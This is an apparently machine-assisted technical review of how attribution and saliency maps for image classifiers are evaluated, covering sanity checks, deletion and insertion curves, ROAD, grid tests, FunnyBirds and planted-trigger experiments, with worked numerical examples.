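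Restricting a BagNet to small patches reduces its accuracy. Brendel and Bethge, who introduced BagNets in 2019, reported that the 33-pixel version's top five answers included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 17-pixel version was roughly as accurate as AlexNet, and the 9-pixel version was less accurate. A BagNet can't use the arrangement of parts that are too far apart to fit in one patch. It can count eyes and patches of fur, but it can't detect that the eyes are above the nose unless one patch contains both. A BagNet's map also explains only the BagNet's own decisions, so training one alongside an existing classifier doesn't reveal how that classifier reached its decision.

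Researchers have used BagNets where the guarantee matters more than the lost accuracy. PatchGuard, a 2021 method by Xiang and colleagues, defends against stickers designed to fool a classifier. A small sticker can affect only a limited number of feature-map positions, so PatchGuard masks suspiciously strong positions before combining the rest. In 2023, Djoumessi Donteu and colleagues adapted a BagNet to grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, adding a penalty that pushes most local scores towards zero. This design suits small lesions because a single patch can contain a whole lesion, but it would be much less suitable for a diagnosis that depends on the distance between two structures.

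## Checking a map on real images

The correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph is unknown, because nobody knows in advance which regions the classifier used. A user can still test whether the map depends on the trained network, then whether it stays nearly the same when the image changes too slightly to see, and then whether the regions it ranks highest affect the output most. This order saves work, since a map that doesn't depend on the network isn't worth testing further.

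### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the map after each stage with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

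In another version of the test, the researchers shuffled the labels of two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks until they reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised their training data and did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how images relate to labels.

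The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when layers of the network were randomized, so both methods passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, hardly changed however many layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no access to the network.

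Convolution explains part of this resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. Inside a uniform area, the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units differs, so the edge stands out in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

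A bird remained visible in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after several stages of randomisation. Each map's rank correlation with the original stayed high if the researchers took absolute values first, but if they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the image can produce this pattern. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are 0 and the rest are 1, and two sets of random numbers stand in for two networks' gradients. Both products are 0 at the same 80% of pixels, so the rank correlation between their absolute values is 0.98, even though the gradients are unrelated. If the signs are kept, the expected correlation is 0. A user should therefore compare signed scores if the method produces them.

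### Why the randomisation test can't rank methods

Random noise does extremely well on this test, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out. One common measure of similarity, SSIM, compares matching patches A and B of two maps and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near 0, so the factor is also near 0 and the map appears to have changed completely. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their good results.

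An accurate map may also stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it whatever weights the upper layers have, so the map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strongly activated units also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every unit in the first is at least ten times as active as any in the second. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the strong group's total contribution to a unit with random weights is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, the skip connections carried so much information past a randomised layer that the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

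The researchers then compared the randomisation test with a form of pixel flipping on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than all three on the randomisation test. Blurring may favour guided backpropagation because it removes the fine detail that the method's maps highlight. Even so, the disagreement between the two tests supports Binder and colleagues' advice to use the randomisation test only as pass or fail.

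Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticise the choice of test images. Many contain a single centred object, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both correctly highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each input to a ResNet-18 contained two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one.

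Guided backpropagation therefore depends at least partly on the weights. But Yona and Greenfeld show only a few examples, and guided backpropagation still discards negative signals, so it can show influence where there is none. Their broader conclusion is more damaging to the test, because a version that every method passes doesn't help in choosing between methods.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposes two fixes, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) develops further. The first averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids comparing two maps for similarity. A map of pure noise is equally complex before and after randomisation, so it does not score well on this version.

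As a simple control, the user can also compute the trained network's map a second time with faint noise added to the image. If this map has a correlation of 0.9 with the original and the random network's map has a correlation of 0.1 with it, the method clearly depends on the weights. If the noisy image's map has a correlation of only 0.15 with the original, the random network's 0.1 is weak evidence of that dependence, because faint noise alone changes the map almost as much.

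Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when a map passes the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noise would have produced the same low similarity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, more accurately describes passing the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

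### Changing the image imperceptibly

Changes too small to see can often alter an image's map a great deal without changing the label. A user can try a mild version of this attack by randomly changing each colour value by one or two brightness levels out of 255. If the logits barely change, the top 10% of pixels in the maps from before and after should overlap far more than the 10% expected by chance. A map that passes may still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack, because random noise is unlikely to be the most damaging change.

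Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee that covers every change up to a certain size:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image and compute a map for each.
2. In every map, set the top K% of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Certify a pixel as important if it is 1 in more than a fraction τ of noisy copies, or as unimportant if it is 0 in more than that fraction. Otherwise, give no verdict.

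The third step includes a statistical margin because 100 copies are only a sample. The verdicts then hold, with 99.9% confidence, for any change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and a majority of τ can't shrink to one half until the shift reaches R. With the study's settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10.

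This radius is very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of one brightness level in about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image. Han and colleagues' attack allowed changes of up to 8 levels in every value, which could add up to a total change of length about 12, or 120 times the radius. The guarantee also covers the majority verdict over noisy copies, not the original map, which may still be unstable.

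Anani and colleagues applied their certification to 12 methods on five networks, using 100 ImageNet photographs. In maps computed at the input layer, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels and LRP had the second largest. The other methods that pass signals back to the pixels had almost none. Maps from the last layer, enlarged to image size, were generally more robust, perhaps because a coarse map has less detail to lose.

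Robust maps were not always informative. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced an almost constant grid pattern that was easy to certify as robust. When the researchers combined four photographs in one image, these maps were no better than chance at identifying the photograph that matched the class. Deleting the pixels they highlighted still made the classifier's confidence fall steeply. The researchers suspect that the grid of holes left by the deletion disrupted the network. If so, the maps passed both the robustness and deletion checks despite being uninformative.

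Failing this check is also ambiguous, because the gradient in a ReLU network can jump after a tiny change to the image. An unstable gradient map may therefore accurately show local sensitivity, but it is still a poor basis for telling a user which part of a photograph mattered.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the classifier's output during pixel flipping, which removes the map's highest-scoring pixels first. An insertion curve plots the output as pixels are restored in the same order to a blank or blurred image. A good map should make the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early.

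The area under each curve summarises it in one number. For insertion, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, use

area = (1/n) Σ_i [f(x_i) − f(x_0)],

where x_0 is the starting image, x_i is the image after i steps, f is the class output and n is the number of steps. Lower areas are better for deletion and higher ones for insertion.

Suppose a photograph has four regions. Either of two seals, a and b, is enough to supply 0.8 of the output, a rock c supplies 0.2, and the water d supplies nothing. Map 1 uses Shapley values and ranks the regions a, b, c, d. Map 2 covers one region at a time, so only the rock gets a positive score. The software breaks the tie among the others alphabetically, which gives c, a, b, d.

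| Step | Deletion, map 1 | Deletion, map 2 | Insertion, map 1 | Insertion, map 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Map 1 has the better area on both curves, but someone who stopped after the first deletion would prefer map 2. The order of tied regions also affects the area. If the software had placed the water second in map 2, that map's deletion area would have been 0.6 instead of 0.4.

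Li and colleagues warn that these tests share the main fault of occlusion, because altering an image can change the output even when the removed pixels were unimportant.

The deletion test is also partly circular for any method that computes its scores by removing regions. Suppose filling region X with grey lowers the output by 0.20, all from lost evidence, while filling region Y lowers it by 0.35, with 0.05 from lost evidence and 0.30 from the network's reaction to the grey. Occlusion with grey ranks Y first, and a deletion test with grey appears to confirm this because removing Y causes the larger fall. A map that correctly ranked X first would get a worse score. The problem is greater for greedy searches and trained explainers, which optimise the curves directly.

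One partial remedy is to build the map with one fill and test it with another. It also helps to draw the same curves for a random ranking, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. A method that doesn't beat all three provides little evidence about the classifier.

### Retraining and less revealing fills

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trained a new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels must have held useful information, because the new network was trained on images with the same fill.

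In one experiment, a network retrained on ImageNet images with 90% of the pixels removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on intact images. The experiment's main result, as summarised in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, was that several attribution methods performed close to random rankings.

That result is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the original classifier. Suppose the original classifier relies on a dog's face, and the map correctly highlights it. When the face is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the body instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the map looks poor. A map could also look good wrongly, by highlighting a cue that predicts the label well but that the original classifier never used.

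The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map closely follows the outline of a bird, painting the highlighted area grey leaves a bird-shaped patch, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. In 2022, Rong and colleagues designed ROAD ("remove and debias") to hide this outline. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, solving the equations for all the missing pixels together, and adds a little noise. It doesn't retrain the network. Large removed areas may still look unusual, as with any smooth fill.

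Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, turn ROAD into a single score by removing pixels in both orders:

ROAD = average over k of [output without the lowest-ranked k% − output without the highest-ranked k%].

The evaluation uses values of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for k. In the seal example, which uses 25, 50 and 75, map 1 scores 0.47 and map 2 scores 0.20. Map 2 scores lower because it ranks seal b third, so removing the lowest-ranked regions soon removes both seals. The score depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map with one dominant region can get the same score as a map whose values are nearly equal.

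### The fill can decide the result

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much the fill matters on breast MRI scans. The researchers trained a vision transformer to label scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and computed deletion curves for 116 test scans with four ways of removing patches. Two filled the patches with values outside the range of the test scans, one extremely dark and one extremely bright. A third filled them with the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the removed patches.

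The table lists the deletion area for a random ranking and three of the methods. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights across layers with the gradients of the class. HiResCAM resembles Grad-CAM but multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

| Ranking | Extreme black | Darkest value in scan | Extreme white | Attention masking |
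| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The paper emphasises that the best method depends on the fill, but the evidence for this is weak. Grad-CAM ranks first with some fills and gradient attention rollout with others, by only 0.001 to 0.010, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap for every fill.

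The more convincing result is that the black fill barely separates the methods from a random ranking. With it, the best method beats random by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM is slightly worse than random with black and clearly better with attention masking. All the areas with black are close to one third, which is what a three-class model would average if a few black patches made its output the same for every scan. Someone who tried only the black fill could have concluded that none of the methods worked.

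The ranking of methods can also differ between deletion and insertion tests. The researchers averaged the maps over all three classes to compare them with attention maps, which don't depend on a class. Among the averaged maps, Grad-SAM, another method that weights attention by gradients, had the best deletion area (0.403, against 0.421 for HiResCAM), while HiResCAM had the best insertion area (0.568, against 0.539 for Grad-SAM). These intervals overlap as well. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random, so much of its advantage came from being computed for a specific class.

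The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. A map can still be faithful to a weak classifier, but the order of the methods may differ for a stronger classifier. The fill's effect on the random ranking is much larger than the uncertainty, so it is safer to generalise.

### Scores that trivial maps can win

Comparisons of class activation maps often use Average Drop, the fall in class probability when the map masks the image. A map of all ones leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score. Poppi and colleagues showed this problem with Fake-CAM, which sets every pixel to 1 except a single pixel in the corner. Fake-CAM contains no information about the network, yet it gets a nearly perfect Average Drop.

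They proposed ADCC, the combined score that Byun and Lee used for ReciproCAM, to prevent this. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one very low component makes the whole score low. On a 224 by 224 image, one of Fake-CAM's components, one minus complexity, is 0.00002, so its ADCC can't exceed 0.00006.

A slightly different trivial map gets around ADCC. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM, which gives every pixel a score of 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Its complexity is 0.5. It produces the same map for every image, so its coherency is 1. Masking with it merely darkens the photograph by half, which many classifiers tolerate. If the class probability falls by 10%,

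ADCC = 3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73.

That score is 73 on the 0-to-100 scale used for ReciproCAM, close to Grad-CAM's 75 on ResNet-50. In Domeniconi and colleagues' tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods. HalfCAM scored low on ROAD, as it should, because nearly all its pixels are tied, so removing those ranked highest has much the same effect as removing those ranked lowest.

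The proposed ARCC score replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the same harmonic mean. HalfCAM then scores poorly because one component is near zero. But ARCC still rewards compact maps, even when the classifier uses the whole scene and its map should be broad. Reporting ROAD and complexity separately would show whether a method scored higher by ranking the pixels well or by highlighting fewer of them.

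### Agreement with people

Some studies compare maps with where people look. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, treat eye-tracking data as ground truth for three types of network on photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces. This is a reasonable test of whether the maps resemble human attention, but it can't establish that they are faithful, because eye movements contain no information about what the classifier computed.

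Judging a map by whether it highlights what a user expects can penalise a faithful map. In an example from Domeniconi and colleagues, a classifier detects tumours by a small cross printed on the X-rays. The faithful map highlights the cross, so a user who expects to see the tumour highlighted rejects the map.

Object outlines have the same problem, as the brain-scan example showed earlier. Li and colleagues note that localisation tests assume a well-trained model bases its predictions on the object. They add that a good map needn't cover the whole object, since a few distinctive parts may be enough for the decision. Low overlap can therefore mean that the map is wrong, that the classifier uses the background, or that it needs only a small part of the object. High overlap is ambiguous too, because objects are often near the centre of a photograph, so a fixed central blob would also score well.

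### What a pass establishes

Each check rules out a particular fault, and a useless map can pass any one of them.

| Check | What a pass rules out | A useless map that can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | The method ignores what the network learned | New random noise on every run |
| Small image changes | The map depends on the invisible changes tested | The same central blob for every image |
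| Deletion and insertion | The ranking is no better than chance with this fill | A map of where the fill disrupts the network most |
| ROAR | The highlighted pixels contain nothing a new network would miss | A map of cues that the original classifier ignores |

Running several checks rules out some of these misleading maps. Noise fails the second check, and the fixed blob fails the first. A map of fill effects is harder to detect because it depends on the network and may be stable, so it needs a deletion test with a different kind of fill.

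Most published results are averages over many images, and a method with a good average can still fail on a particular photograph. For a single important image, the user can draw deletion curves for the map and for 100 random rankings of equally large regions. If the area under the map's curve is smaller than for 99 of the 100 random rankings, the map's ranking is very unlikely to be luck, at least for the fill used to cover the regions. The user still has to cover the highlighted regions separately and together to learn whether each is enough by itself or all of them are necessary.

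## Testing on cases where the answer is known

The previous checks can expose bad maps but can't confirm that a map is correct. Researchers therefore construct cases where they know at least part of the answer. They disconnect a region from the output, render images with parts they can remove cleanly, or train a network to rely on a mark they planted.

### Grids of photographs

The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG) combines four photographs of different classes into one image and explains the logit of one of those classes. The map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the matching photograph:

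L = (sum of positive scores on the photograph) / (sum of positive scores on the whole grid).

A uniform map scores 0.25, and a map that highlights only the matching photograph scores 1. But an accurate map can score below 1, because every photograph in the grid can influence the logit. If a collie supplies 6 units of evidence for "collie" and a husky in the next cell supplies 2, a perfectly accurate map scores 0.75.

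The DiFull test in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses a grid of photographs. It runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own head. Each logit depends on only one photograph, so any score outside that photograph is an error. The bottom right photograph has the same class as the top left one, which reveals methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

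DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each head uses only the positions above its own photograph, so a neighbouring photograph can affect a head only through pixels near the border that fall within the receptive field. The results were close to those of DiFull. In the example maps for VGG-19, only a narrow strip of the neighbouring photographs received any gradient, which fits the earlier evidence that effective receptive fields are small.

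Each test used 2,000 maps per method, computed only from photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The comparison first covered VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended it to seven convolutional networks.

At the pixel level, gradient methods did badly on GridPG, where positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the matching photograph as on it. They did almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. A gradient map can therefore exclude every pixel that can't affect the output and still be too noisy to show which of the other pixels matter.

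Occlusion also did almost perfectly on DiFull, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the logit. Its pixel-level results on GridPG were weaker, but the window was only 16 pixels wide, on photographs 224 pixels wide. Small windows often miss large objects, so a larger window might have done better.

RISE did poorly on both tests. It gives irrelevant pixels the average output instead of zero, and this offset alone can greatly lower the score. For example, if every pixel in the matching photograph scores 0.6 and every other pixel scores 0.5, L is only 0.29, even though the matching photograph scores highest. Subtracting the offset would help but wouldn't remove the random error. With the study's 1,000 masks and an output of about 0.5, an irrelevant pixel's score would still vary by around 0.016 if each mask either showed or hid it completely.

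Rao and colleagues sorted the maps for one grid cell from best to worst and averaged them within six groups, such as the best 2% and the worst 2%. The RISE maps located the right photograph in about half the cases and were noisy in the rest, so a few example maps could have made RISE look consistently accurate or consistently noisy.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the head of a network, while a pixel-level gradient method has to explain every layer. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, treating everything before the chosen layer as preprocessing.

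Most of the apparent differences between the methods disappeared when they were all applied at the last layer. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion of feature-map positions all did about as well on GridPG there as Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, Grad-CAM did worse than a uniform map when it was applied to the input pixels. Its usual advantage therefore comes largely from the layer people apply it to.

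For ResNets, this agreement follows mostly from the methods' formulas, because the three gradient-based methods all reduce to CAM's position scores, apart from scaling and clipping. The agreement on VGG networks is more informative because their heads are nonlinear.

A map computed at the last layer explains only the final step, and enlarging it can put the evidence on the wrong pixels. As an alternative, Rao and colleagues' extended study computes integrated gradients at the pixels and blurs the map. Suppose the pixel scores are 3, −2, 3 and −2 in the matching photograph and 2, −3, 2 and −3 in its neighbour. Only 60% of the positive attribution is then in the matching photograph. Averaging the scores within each photograph gives 0.5 and −0.5, which raises that share to 100%.

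On VGG-19, a wide enough blur made integrated gradients more accurate than last-layer Grad-CAM on GridPG. The two methods' scores also became more correlated across grids, with the rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG-19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152, although the maps didn't necessarily match pixel by pixel. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG-19 but not on ResNets or on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation. The researchers suggest this is because batch normalisation centres values around zero, which makes the signs of the products nearly arbitrary.

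Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every layer, but only with settings that favour positive contributions. The extended study also shows that rewriting a network in an equivalent form can make the method give high scores to pixels with no influence, so a good result in the grid tests doesn't guarantee a faithful map elsewhere.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

The grid tests alter a network after training. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, instead trained a version of VGG-16 in which part of the image can't affect the output. They fixed the head's weights at zero for the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature map. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

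The receptive-field formula gives the area that the network can't use. At this layer, positions are 16 pixels apart, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide and the effective padding is 90. The lowest connected row of the feature map, row 4 counting from 0, therefore covers pixel rows −26 to 169. Pixel rows 170 to 223, which make up 24% of the image, can't affect any logit, even though the researchers disconnected 64% of the feature map.

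The researchers made 100 test images by joining the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another from the same class. They made another 100 with an image generator, asking for one animal stacked on top of another of its kind. In both sets, one animal was mostly or entirely in the unusable area. For each map, they calculated the Euclidean length of the scores in that area as a percentage of the Euclidean length of all the scores.

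| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Opti-CAM results come from a 2025 summary, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*. A uniform map, which carries no information, would score 49 (100 × √0.24), so Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than that. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to only about 5% of the squared scores, so it is better than it may look, though the correct value is zero.

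The error comes from giving each channel a single weight for the whole grid. At a disconnected position the logit's gradient is zero, but Grad-CAM uses the channel's average gradient there. HiResCAM uses each position's own gradient, so it gives zero at that position. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM calculate channel weights by perturbation, but they also apply each weight everywhere. An animal in the unusable area activates many of the same channels as the one above it, so Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlight it too.

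Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive at any disconnected position where the image isn't blank. With random weights, the score before clipping is equally likely to be positive or negative, so replacing the negative values with zero leaves a positive average. The trained network is therefore better evidence of a practical problem.

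In an ordinary ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last layer doesn't have this fault, because average pooling gives every position the same gradient. DiFull gives each photograph its own head, so the gradient is no longer the same at every position, which is why Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class even on ResNets. The result therefore raises a serious concern about Grad-CAM on networks like VGG-16, but only a minor one about its usual use on a ResNet.

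### Which methods must give zero

Plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad must give zero to a pixel that can't affect the logit. Occlusion must give zero to every window entirely inside the unusable area. A window that crosses the border can change the output, and averaging over windows then spreads some of that window's score to unusable pixels.

If revealing a region never changes the output, its Shapley value is also exactly zero, even when software estimates it from a few random orders. LIME can give the region a small weight by chance, and RISE adds its usual offset, so neither guarantees a score of zero.

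Receptive-field methods that remove a position must give a disconnected position a score of zero, but ReciproCAM, which keeps only one position at a time, may not. Keeping only a disconnected position produces the same output as an empty feature map. Suppose that output is 0.10, while the highest output for any position is 0.30 and the lowest is 0.05. ReciproCAM's rescaling then gives the disconnected position a score of (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05) = 0.2. Subtracting the output for an empty map, instead of the lowest output, would correct this.

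### Birds with removable parts

Disconnecting a region can reveal false highlights, but it can't show whether a method ranks the usable regions correctly. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with 50,500 rendered images of 50 cartoon bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Rendering a bird again without its beak leaves no grey patch or blurred hole.

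The training images also included birds with missing parts, so the test images weren't unusual for the network. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the training label divided the probability equally among them.

To score a map, the researchers added up its attribution on each of the five parts, then compared the parts' ranking with their ranking by how much the logit fell when each was removed. They converted the rank correlation ρ to (1 + ρ)/2, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate completeness score measured whether the highlighted parts were enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changed it, and whether the map left out unimportant parts.

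| Method | Ranking, VGG-16 | Ranking, ResNet-50 | Ranking, ViT-B/16 | Completeness, VGG-16 | Completeness, ResNet-50 | Completeness, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
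| LIME | – | – | – | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Integrated gradients and LIME were good at finding a useful set of parts. Ranking the parts was much harder, and the ranking from integrated gradients on ResNet-50 had a correlation of only 0.18 with the measured effects. LIME has no ranking score because the study used it only to mark regions as important or unimportant.

A BagNet with 33-pixel patches scored 0.76 for ranking and 0.93 for completeness. It had the highest overall score, 0.90, compared with 0.86 for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. This is good evidence that a small receptive field makes a network easier to explain, although the lead isn't decisive, because retraining the network changed the overall score of other methods by up to 0.039.

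The low ranking scores may partly reflect the reference ranking. The researchers chose the 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations, so removing one part should leave only one matching species in roughly 86% to 96% of cases. Training therefore usually rewarded the network for giving the same answer without that part. Removing a part still changes the logit slightly, but the order of these small changes may be partly accidental. A method that divides credit between redundant parts, such as the Shapley value, could also rank them differently without being wrong.

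RISE's offset gives larger parts more total attribution, as a uniform map would. If larger parts also tend to matter more, RISE could get a good ranking score just because of part size. The comparison doesn't include a uniform map, which would have tested this.

The researchers also used the images to test whether the maps depend on the class. They made maps for two other species that each shared a different pair of parts with the bird, and checked whether each map favoured the shared pair. Integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the three networks, where 0.5 is chance. Discarding the signs lowered these scores to between 0.74 and 0.86, so negative attributions help to distinguish the classes. Grad-CAM scored only 0.48 on the transformer.

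### Planted triggers

A more realistic use of attribution is to find a flaw in a trained model. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) used networks with planted triggers, which are features that make the network predict an attacker's chosen class. It tested whether 16 methods from the Captum software library could locate the trigger in an image.

Each map's error was the average absolute difference between its values, which ranged from −1 to 1, and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map of zeros. The other 15 methods almost never beat the blank map.

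Comparing a map's average error with that of a blank map can be misleading. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image. A blank map then has an average error of 0.05. A map that gives the trigger a score of 1 and everything else 0.06 does worse, with an error of 0.057, although anyone looking at it would spot the trigger immediately. By the grid score, 47% of its attribution is on the trigger, compared with 5% for a uniform map. Yet a map that highlights a single trigger pixel and nothing else has a lower average error than the blank map.

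The result therefore shows only that occlusion produced clean maps, in which the trigger stood out against a background close to zero, while most other maps had too much attribution elsewhere. A person might still have found the trigger with those other maps. Occlusion may also have had an advantage, because a compact trigger that controls the output is an ideal target for a sliding window. Occlusion would do less well if an image contained two triggers that were each sufficient to produce the output.

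### Cues that the user doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could reveal a model's reliance on a cue to users who, unlike the evaluators in the trigger test, didn't know what to look for. They added artificial cues to training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and then tested attribution maps, explanations based on human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training images.

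None of these was effective when the cue was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps can show only locations, so a map that highlights the background looks the same whether the classifier relies on the blur or on the grass.

Attribution maps can also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, described earlier, this happened with networks that had never encountered a watermark in training. A user who retrains a model every time a map highlights a watermark will therefore waste a lot of work.

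*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective. It evaluates an explanation method by how much its output differs between models that learned a spurious cue and models that didn't. This is a reasonable test of whether the explanations contain any information about the cue. But a user normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so a measurable difference between the two groups may not help them much.

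### Attribution or simply looking at examples

Attribution maps should also be compared with the simpler method of sorting test images by prediction and looking for what each group has in common. In the husky example, someone who put all the images classified as "wolf" side by side would probably notice the snow. Maps are worth computing and checking only if they reveal something this method would miss.

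The LIME experiment leaves this open because the students had seen only ten predictions before they saw the maps. A fairer comparison would give one group maps and another group the same time with a large, sorted set of photographs. As of early 2023, no published study seems to have made this comparison.

One reply is that some cues are easy to overlook, like the thin dark border that attribution maps revealed on the leopard pictures. Another is that examples can't separate cues that always occur together. If every wolf photograph also contains snow, sorting the photographs won't reveal whether the classifier uses the wolf or the snow, but covering the snow might. This second reply, though, supports experiments on the image more than it supports maps, because a user who already suspects the snow can cover it without computing a map.

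Attribution has also worked outside image classification. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues used attributions on the words of a text to help people find small changes that would fool a language classifier. The method required a lot of human effort, however, and searched only near existing examples.

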